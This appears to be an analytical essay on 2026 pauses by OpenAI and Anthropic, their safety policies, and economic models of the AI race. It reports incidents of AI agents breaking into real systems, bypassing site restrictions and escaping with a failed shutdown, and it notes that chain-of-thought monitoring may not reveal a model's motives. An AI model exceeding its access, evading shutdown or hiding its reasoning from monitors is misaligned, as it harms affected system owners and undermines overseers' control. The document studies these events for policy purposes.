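After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Three organizations were affected. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explained that these models had not technically escaped, since they had internet access by mistake. Meta also had an incident with its agents. Scientific American reported one expert's view that some companies may have been less forthcoming than OpenAI.

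Rivals were slower to change their training. On August 14, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Several chief executives called for a slower pace in September, and Anthropic delayed a training run in November, but too much else had happened by then to attribute either to OpenAI's August halt.

In the rule for acting alone, q therefore seems to have been fairly high for disclosing an incident and close to zero for pausing, at least in the first weeks. Admitting an accident is less embarrassing once a competitor has done it, whereas a pause sets back the second company about as much as it does the first. OpenAI also announced its two-week halt only afterward, so rivals had no chance to join it or plan around it.

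### Criteria that outsiders cannot check

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign and argued that companies should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. By that measure, a short pause can be good, but outsiders need to know the standards to judge it. OpenAI restarted its large run after introducing new requirements, without publishing what result would have kept the run on hold. It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework while applying it.

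The results OpenAI did publish show a large improvement, but they don't rule out occasional break-in attempts by Astra. In a simulation based on the July incident, with the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. If OpenAI ran 100 such tests, a model that tries to break in 3 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing them all. Over 1,000 similar tasks, such a model would try about 30 times.

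The new monitoring relies partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Forlini notes that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that this reasoning doesn't always reveal a model's real motives. Pachocki said OpenAI knew of this risk and had designed its training to make such concealment less likely.

OpenAI's record on disclosure is mixed. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes an incident the company kept quiet about while dealing with the Hugging Face break-in. Australian authorities learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on a government statistics site in June. But OpenAI published its account of the September 20 escape, including the failed shutdown, within a week.

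The head of safety could avoid some of these doubts. Before her company delays its model, she could write down which test results would end the delay and give the document to an outside evaluator. Her colleagues could still overrule her, but the evaluator would be able to tell if they changed the standard.

### How long the restraint lasted

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers due an upgrade in October got one two and a half to seven weeks late. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the upgrade came with lower prices for developers and stricter safeguards against hacking, which OpenAI said might hinder some legitimate security work. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that early testers complained that the new models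 got stuck in loops or stopped before finishing a task. OpenAI replied that some testers had missed last-minute improvements.

The delays that outsiders can measure lasted weeks, and OpenAI kept releasing other models in the meantime. Seven weeks may have been long enough to deal with the deception, but OpenAI made that judgment itself. Success with one model also doesn't guarantee success with the next. On September 1, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, and four weeks later it judged the successor unfit for release. A developer that wants to maintain such a standard may have to delay every new model, whether or not its rivals do the same.

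## AI: Anthropic's pledge to pause, its withdrawal and the delay of November 2026

In 2023, before any emergency, Anthropic promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, almost regardless of what its rivals did. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. In November 2026 it announced that it had delayed its next model anyway, without waiting for other developers to join.

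### The promise of 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to adopt stricter safeguards, grouped into AI Safety Levels, if a model reached certain dangerous abilities. Level 3, for example, applied to a model that made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks did, or that showed early signs of acting on its own. This level required better protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numerical values that training produces. Anthropic would test for such abilities each time the effective computing behind its models grew fourfold, and every three months to catch other improvements.

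If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic had to pause the training of more powerful models until they were. The original policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. A revision in October 2024 added a wider exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, as long as it acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to act.

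The pledge apparently never stopped a training run. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had introduced the Level 3 safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. It had left Level 4 and above, the most expensive part of the promise, largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more.

Other companies soon wrote similar policies. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft followed in early 2025. Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write theirs, which is plausible, but governments were also asking for such policies. Britain had requested them from the leading companies before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to write safety policies.

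### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's earlier policy had committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whether or not other developers did the same. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

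The two lists differ most for the most powerful models. The policy recommends that, once AI can automate the work of top research teams, a developer show that stealing its models wouldn't help even the most capable governments do much more harm. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, which may or may not achieve that level of protection.

The policy justifies the change by arguing that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to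 stop training AI models".

Among Anthropic's other reasons was the difficulty of measuring the risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. A pause that depends on reaching a risk threshold is hard to trigger, or to justify to others, if nobody can tell where the threshold is.

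Some of the planned safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which judged that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining Levels 4 and 5 so loosely that it could easily comply, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose. If so, withdrawing the pledge openly was more honest than loosening the definitions.

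### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. Two of them involve a "highly capable" model, which in practice meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will delay development and release as long as that takes, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.

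If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind, it will match or exceed their overall level of safety, and will delay until it can do so.

If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy with about the same effort or less, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

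These conditions are narrow. Anthropic's lead shrinks as it delays, and the lead is what justifies the delay. If Anthropic were three months ahead and regarded anything over a month as significant, it would have to delay for only about two months, however dangerous the model still was. The commitment to match careful competitors applies only if all the relevant competitors are careful. If four rivals were about to have such models, and each had an independent 70 percent chance of being able to show that its models were safe, the chance that all four could do so would be only 24 percent, so the commitment would usually not apply.

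The appendix does not commit Anthropic to delay in a close race against a careless rival, the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. A conditional pause of the kind Irving defends would also let Anthropic resume if others didn't follow, but it would at least require Anthropic to stop first.

In April the company added that it might pause in other circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, keeps the three commitments and says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases they don't cover. Under its new definition, a model is highly capable if it can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research.

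### Whether Anthropic broke its word

The Next Web said that Anthropic had weakened its safety pledge, and listed the change among the paradoxes of a company that warns about its own technology. Anthropic didn't break a promise in the narrow sense, because it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, it announced the change openly, and no model had yet met the conditions for a pause.

But the purpose of promising in advance is to settle what a company will do before doing it becomes difficult. The problem of competition was also already known. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, had raised a similar concern in *We're Not Ready*, an October 2023 essay. He wrote that the whole world would pause if it were up to him, but he was less sure about a partial pause. He supported policies like Anthropic's as a good compromise between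 people who disagreed about the danger.

Karnofsky's doubt that a partial pause would help is a fair defense of the new policy, since a pause by one company is the most partial kind. But it also makes the original promise look careless. If informed supporters already had this doubt in 2023, Anthropic should have written the condition about competitors into the first version. People who took jobs there because of the pledge can reasonably feel misled, and Amodei says many recruits came because of particular responsible practices.

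The withdrawal also affects how far rivals can trust Anthropic's future promises. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, judges in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. He also argues that outsiders can't always see when events have forced its decisions. A competitor that agrees won't treat Anthropic's promise to slow down as a reason to slow down itself.

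The head of safety's company could avoid this problem by promising less. It would be more likely to keep a promise to test every new model for two extra weeks, whatever its rivals did, than a promise to stop indefinitely.

### Holding back Mythos

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and kept it off general sale because it was so good at hacking. Selected organizations could use it through the Project Glasswing program to find and repair flaws in their software. The reasoning resembles that for an embargo on disclosing a software flaw, since defenders can start work before attackers have the same tool.

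The restriction lasted about two months. On June 9, Anthropic released a version of the model to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that people objected to the company doing this without telling them, and that it agreed to tell them in future. The US government then took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), so the company didn't choose all of its delays that summer.

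Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of its best model. The protection this provided depends on how far ahead the model was. In its June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anthropic therefore made a real sacrifice for an uncertain benefit. Restricting the model was still easier than halting training, because a company that withholds one model can keep developing the next.

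### A summer pause that came out later

In early September, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called Anthropic the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI.

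The pauses affected only some training environments. Anthropic used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reported that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and assigned pretraining researchers to safeguards and security. It reported that product teams stopped developing new features during this time.

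Anthropic also paused some training that summer, although it had said on August 14 that it saw no need to pause work on its most capable models. The pause followed Anthropic's own incidents and may have begun before OpenAI's announcement on August 18, so Anthropic probably wasn't imitating OpenAI. If OpenAI did influence the decision, it was mainly by admitting the Hugging Face break-in, after which Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models.

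### The delay of November

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company had decided that the next generation required better alignment and security than the company then had, especially better protection for the model's weights. Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also said the delay would grow if the company wasn't satisfied by January.

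None of the three commitments in the appendix clearly required this delay. The reasoning is close to that of the abandoned 2023 policy, under which Anthropic would also have stopped because its safeguards weren't ready. This time, however, the company published no standard that the safeguards have to meet, so outsiders won't be able to tell in January whether Anthropic has met one or has simply stopped waiting.

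Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that they come mainly from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). These transfers may slow Anthropic more than the six-week delay will, because they have no planned end.

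Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more powerful successors. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Much of Anthropic's work continued. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) cites a footnote in which Amodei says smaller-scale research continues and will let the company make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". Anthropic also kept selling its existing models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9. But it paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse, and limited the internal use of one frontier model until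 it had done more tests.

### How much six weeks is worth

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But OpenAI's customers had just waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for an upgrade, so Anthropic may have lost little ground to its closest rival.

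Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is so small because research continues during the delay, and the run can use whatever methods researchers have found by the time it starts.

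Lifland expects more from the waiting period. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout a rapid takeoff in AI progress, he estimates that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These numbers come from a model of a process that nobody has yet observed, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. The comparison between the measures is more useful than any single figure, and it suggests that the waiting period matters more, though it is less conspicuous.

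Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks even the 14-day wait is close to worthless. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models will come between the start of rapid self-improvement and the dangerous stage. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, which might be enough to notice a problem but hardly enough to solve a difficult one.

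Outsiders cannot be sure that the delay was a sacrifice. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would be tempted to expose such a public claim if it were false. The outside evaluators now working inside the company could check more reliably, if Anthropic let them publish the answer.

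Anthropic had gone public on November 19, raising $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened on the day of the essay, though this may have been because of rumors over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption. If the delay cost shareholders nothing, rivals have less reason to take it as a sign of real danger.

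### From the employees' letter to the White House

In the five months before the November delay, calls for a slower pace went from a research report to an agreement with the White House. The evidence that each step caused the next is stronger for some steps than for others, although Anthropic's account of its own influence suggests that they all did.

On June 4, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years and asked leading laboratories to slow down or pause temporarily. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's report may have encouraged the employees, but they work with these systems every day and could see the acceleration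 for themselves.

The letter clearly influenced the language of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, in which Amodei used its phrase and linked to its website. But he gave two other reasons for writing. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly able to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and potentially do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

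He may also have felt pressure from his own staff. Days earlier, an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon had resigned, warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that the company's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, agreed with Coxon and estimated the risk at more than 10 percent within ten years.

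The essay proposed that companies give outside evaluators "employee-like access", that democratic governments and companies coordinate on standards and pace, and that the United States seek an understanding with China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access.

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's xAI and Google DeepMind agreed the same day. The essay almost certainly caused the timing, since three rivals would hardly have chosen that Saturday independently, but it probably didn't change their minds. OpenAI had already halted some of its training, and its chief scientist had called for ways to coordinate slowdowns. Agreeing was also easy, because it didn't commit the others to doing anything that week. Two days before the essay, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers train on, had objected to slowing down.

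On September 29, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Its commitments are voluntary. Amodei says the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators. He doesn't say that Anthropic's example led to those steps, and the accord's timing, 17 days after the essay, doesn't prove that it did.

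The government had its own reasons to act. It had already taken Anthropic's models off the market in June, and officials had learned of the employees' letter and the Hugging Face incident without Amodei's help. The White House was also not eager to copy him. Kahn (2026) recounted that in August the presidential adviser David Sacks had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers.

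The government appears to have moved some companies that Anthropic's example hadn't. On December 3, the White House said that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia, whose chief executive had in September opposed slowing down. None of those commitments requires a company to delay a model.

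Anthropic's November delay also had several possible causes. Amodei presents it as a voluntary step toward the laws he proposes, but it also followed weeks of criticism. On November 5, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an independent group's finding that the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. A coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory, and more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The critics may deserve some credit for the delay, though most wanted much more.

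### The race to the top

Amodei explains this mixture of speed and restraint as a "race to the top". He means showing that responsible practices are possible and letting market pressure push other companies to adopt them, rather than reaching powerful AI before less careful people do. Rivals can use published safety methods, and they may copy a practice to stop losing recruits or customers to the company that has it. Detailed public reports on risk also help governments and the public watch the industry. By this account, Anthropic's existence lowers the overall danger.

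The Responsible Scaling Policy is a fair test of whether rivals follow one developer's lead, and the result is mixed. Rivals did adopt similar documents, and Anthropic points out that laws in California, New York and the European Union now require safety frameworks. But Anthropic withdrew the policy's central commitment, the pledge to pause. In April 2025, six months after Anthropic added an exception for cases where a rival released a dangerous system, OpenAI added a similar one that allowed it to relax its requirements. OpenAI may not have been copying Anthropic, but companies seem at least as willing to adopt each other's exceptions as each other's promises.

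A deeper objection, from Mowshowitz, is that Anthropic leads by example by building models at the frontier, which encourages rivals to go faster as well as to be more careful. If its best practices are still far from adequate, as he believes, the extra care doesn't make up for the extra speed. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the case for staying in the lead.

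### Who gains from a slower race

A slowdown that applies to everyone tends to preserve the existing ranking, which benefits whoever is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) suspects that this explains the September proposals. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had had two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that he wasn't worried enough to delay the share offering. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) makes a similar point about the company's June call for a slowdown, which came days after it had reportedly filed for the offering.

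Regulation can also help a leading developer by burdening smaller competitors more heavily. If mandatory audits cost every developer $20 million a year, Anthropic, which in August was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, would spend about 0.03 percent of its revenue on them, while a company with revenue of $200 million would spend 10 percent. Karpf complains that Amodei asks the government to require the tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Karpf also doubts that the evaluators will be independent, because without a legal mandate they depend on the company's goodwill, and the best of them may hope for a job there. Sacks called the November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they govern.

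The suspicion fits the calls for common rules better than Anthropic's own delay, because a leader that slows down alone lets its rivals catch up instead of protecting its lead. The suspicion also doesn't explain why Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, endorsed a plan that would supposedly keep their companies behind, unless they thought the endorsement committed them to nothing or expected to gain over smaller competitors too.

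Still, a lone delay can have political value. Anthropic announced its delay in the same essay that asked Congress for new laws, a few weeks before a new Congress was due to take office, and a company asking for restrictions is more persuasive if it has just restricted itself. Anthropic also benefits from better protection of its weights, which are its most valuable property. It therefore gave up less overall by delaying, though these benefits don't make the delay a pretense. A rival with less to gain from Congress may find the same six weeks harder to give up.

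## What models of the AI race predict when one developer slows

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed for weeks in 2026, but too much else was happening to tell how much their rivals responded. Economists have instead calculated the response in models where companies race toward powerful AI and a disaster would hurt them all. In these models, one company's restraint may end the race, change nothing, or provide about a quarter of the safety that a rule for all companies would.

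*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of the AI race. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, and its safety level is the chance that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. Suppose skill also ranges from 0 to 1, no team knows any team's skill, including its own, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 percent.

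Armstrong and colleagues don't consider what happens if one team takes full precautions and tells the others, but it can be worked out from their model's rules. In a race of two, the other team can win while taking fewer risks, so it raises its safety level to 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 12 percent. The cautious team also benefits, because its chance of building a working AI rises from 25 to 33 percent. In a race of five, the other four teams still have to beat each other, so the chance of disaster falls only from 80 to about 75 percent.

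### One company slows and two keep racing

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, describes a race between three equal companies. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses once what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. If the share for capabilities is 50 percent, the race takes 18 months.

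At any moment, the danger from one company's model is:

(danger of having the model + danger of each advance × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

S is the company's stock of safety knowledge, which grows by about 0.086 a month. A model that arrives a year later, at the same speed of progress, is therefore 36 percent as dangerous. Slowing down allows more time for safety research before each advance, but also means more months with each dangerous model. If the companies learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the race.

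In this model, a disaster at any of the three companies ruins them all. If there is no disaster, a single winner gets half of the industry's value and the companies split the other half equally. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

Gan then asks how much safety a month of delay must bring before a company will accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, the monthly risks added up over the whole race. With N companies, a month of delay must lower it by at least:

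Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), κ is how much a month's head start raises the odds of winning (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). For three companies, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month, and the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that. Under a rule that sets the same pace for everyone, no company can win the prize by hurrying, so the hurdle drops to r, or 0.25 percent a month.

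The three racing companies therefore spend half their computing power on research, and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. If all three followed the best common rule, the research share would fall to 0.06 percent, the race would lengthen to 69 months, and the chance of disaster would fall to 6 percent. The table shows how the 75 percent chance changes if only one company slows down.

| Research share of the company that slows | Rivals' research share | Chance of disaster if one slows | Chance if all three adopt that share | Part of the common rule's gain |
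|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals slow down out of self-interest. Once one company has almost stopped, each of the other two has nearly an even chance of winning the prize, up from one in three, so a further head start is worth a little less to them. With a smaller prize, though, a slight slowdown by one company would make the others speed up.

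Under the model's payoff formula, a company that cuts its research to 0.06 percent loses about a fifth of its expected payoff, while each rival's payoff more than doubles. A company that cuts its research to 10 percent loses only about 2 percent of its expected payoff, because it finishes just ten months later and everyone is likelier to survive. This smaller cut still provides a large part of the benefit, so the 27 percent figure alone understates the case for lone restraint in this model.

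The numbers are less reliable than they look. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters chose them by judgment. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, then set κ to a value that would make them want to do so. The model therefore calculates how much a head start must matter to explain a race, rather than predicting one.

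If the chance of disaster at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of κ fits, because the companies would want to spend more than half their computing power on research even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though Gan expects the risk in a full-speed race to be higher than these general estimates.

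### A leader that waits for its rival

In Gan's model, companies can't revise their decisions during the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can see each other's progress and change speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the companies can. Danger arises only while the leader is ahead of safety research, and it usually increases as that lead grows. The follower adds no danger until it catches up.

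Under what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the follower always races. The leader may race at first, but it eventually pauses until its rival or safety research catches up. Once the companies are level and safety research has caught up with them, both advance at the speed of safety research. In this model, the race ends because the leader gives up its lead, which is what companies usually fear about pausing. If the companies are already far ahead of safety research, though, the leader never pauses, because it would lose too much growth while its existing models remained dangerous.

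Whether pacing can last depends on the size of the danger. Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a company's own profit by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 15 percent. Safety research advances at half the companies' top speed, and the companies discount future profits by 10 percent a year. For simplicity, assume the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far the leader is ahead of safety research.

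By racing instead of pacing, a company makes an extra half-year of progress each year. If both race, each gains half the difference between 20 and 15, or 2.5 percent a year. A company that races alone gains half of 20, or 10 percent a year. When the risk is below 2.5 percent a year, both do better by racing, and no promise to pace would hold. When it is above 10 percent, a leader does better by pacing for a while even if its rival never slows, so the race can't be permanent. Between 2.5 and 10 percent, either mutual pacing or mutual racing can last, because each company wants to do what it expects the other to do.

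In that middle range, a leader has to guess what its rival will do after catching up. Suppose the leader is three months ahead, is level with safety research, and faces a yearly risk of 5 percent if it races. If it slows to the pace of safety research, the rival catches up in six months. If the rival then slows to that pace too, the leader earns about 29 percent more than by racing from the start. If the rival keeps racing, the leader resumes racing and earns about 2 percent less. Slowing is therefore worthwhile if the rival is at least 8 percent likely to slow too. At a yearly risk of 3 percent, the possible gain and loss are each about 3 percent, and the rival has to be at least 55 percent likely to slow.

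Whether a leader slows also depends on the size of its lead. At a risk of 3 percent, it would give up a lead of at most about five months, even if it were sure that its rival would join. At 5 percent, it would give up a lead of more than two years.

A company can also get some protection by pausing alone when it is level with its rival. The rival then moves ahead and controls the danger by itself. It would lose all its future profits in a disaster, so it has a reason to be careful, and its care protects the paused company too. Fudenberg and Koh use this to calculate a minimum payoff that each company can count on, whatever pattern the two fall into, and from that an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any date. The result holds only if safety research moves at more than half the companies' top speed, the companies discount the future heavily, and the rival understands the danger.

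Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a company can race on unreleased models before its rival notices. In the example, at a risk of 3 percent, companies can sustain pacing only if they reveal new models within about 11 months of building them. At 5 percent, the delay can be nearly five years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay.

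An earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), covers companies that can't restart once they stop. A company wants to continue as long as another month raises its profits by a larger proportion than it raises the chance of disaster. Once that is no longer true for two companies that are level in the race, either can stop, knowing that the other will see this and stop at once. But if news of a stop travels slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. A company that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped without the news getting out, much like the head of safety with four unanswered letters.

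Better monitoring doesn't always help in *Racing to Ruin*. When companies are only moderately confident that their rivals are rational, faster news about rivals can tempt each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and then neither stops early. Stopping early works again only when the news becomes even faster. If companies have too little confidence in each other, they race until disaster strikes.

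### Deploying at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) has the bleakest result. It models two rivals, such as the United States and China, that could each deploy an AI able to do any intellectual work a human can. Suppose a working system is worth 100 to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other side. Deploying it costs 10, and it has a 60 percent chance of working. If it fails, each side loses 200.

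The side that deploys first can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 − 10, or −30. The side that lets its rival go first can expect −80, because it faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of the prize. Each side therefore prefers to go first, even though it expects to lose. If each side would lose 2,000 in a disaster instead of 200, the two figures become −750 and −800. The advantage of going first is still 50, because the expected loss from disaster is the same whichever side goes first. Tan calls this situation a "suicide region". When the loss is 200, the region covers every prize worth between about 17 and 150, and it widens as the loss grows.

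This result assumes that the rival is certain to deploy. Suppose instead that, if the first side waits, the rival deploys with probability p and otherwise nothing happens. Waiting is then worth −80p, which is better than −30 if p is below 37.5 percent. With the larger disaster, waiting is better if p is below 94 percent. A worse disaster is therefore a strong reason to wait unless the rival is almost certain to deploy.

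Tan accepts part of this point, saying that the model describes a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. In a 2025 RAND report on the choice before a race begins, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint can last if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

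Tan then applies the unilateralist's curse to the race. Suppose one side believes that its own system has a 60 percent chance of working but that its rival's has only 50. Its expected loss from letting the rival go first rises from 80 to 100, and Tan calls this extra 20 the "saviour premium", a further reason to hurry. If the loss from a disaster is 2,000 instead of 200, the premium rises to 200, so the people most afraid of a disaster can have the strongest reason to race.

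Each side judges its own safety against the other's, and they can't both be the safer one. The side that most overrates its own safety is the most eager to deploy. This resembles the unilateralist's curse that Bostrom and colleagues described, in which several actors judge the same act and the one that most overestimates its value goes ahead. A company that races because it thinks its rivals are careless should therefore first ask an outside evaluator to compare their safety with its own.

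Tan proposes changing the payoffs rather than asking developers for restraint. In the first version of the example, a rule giving the losing side 47 percent of the prize would remove the reason to deploy too early. So would an extra penalty of twice each side's loss from the disaster, charged to the side whose system fails. Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit large enough to cover that penalty for a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still narrow the suicide region.

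### Why the models disagree

All of these models assume that a disaster hurts the company that held back as much as the one that caused it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out this assumption in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The race model in *To regulate or not* (2019) instead puts the risk only on companies that skip precautions. A cautious company in that model is safe from its rivals' carelessness, so the model poorly describes AI agents that attack other people's computers.

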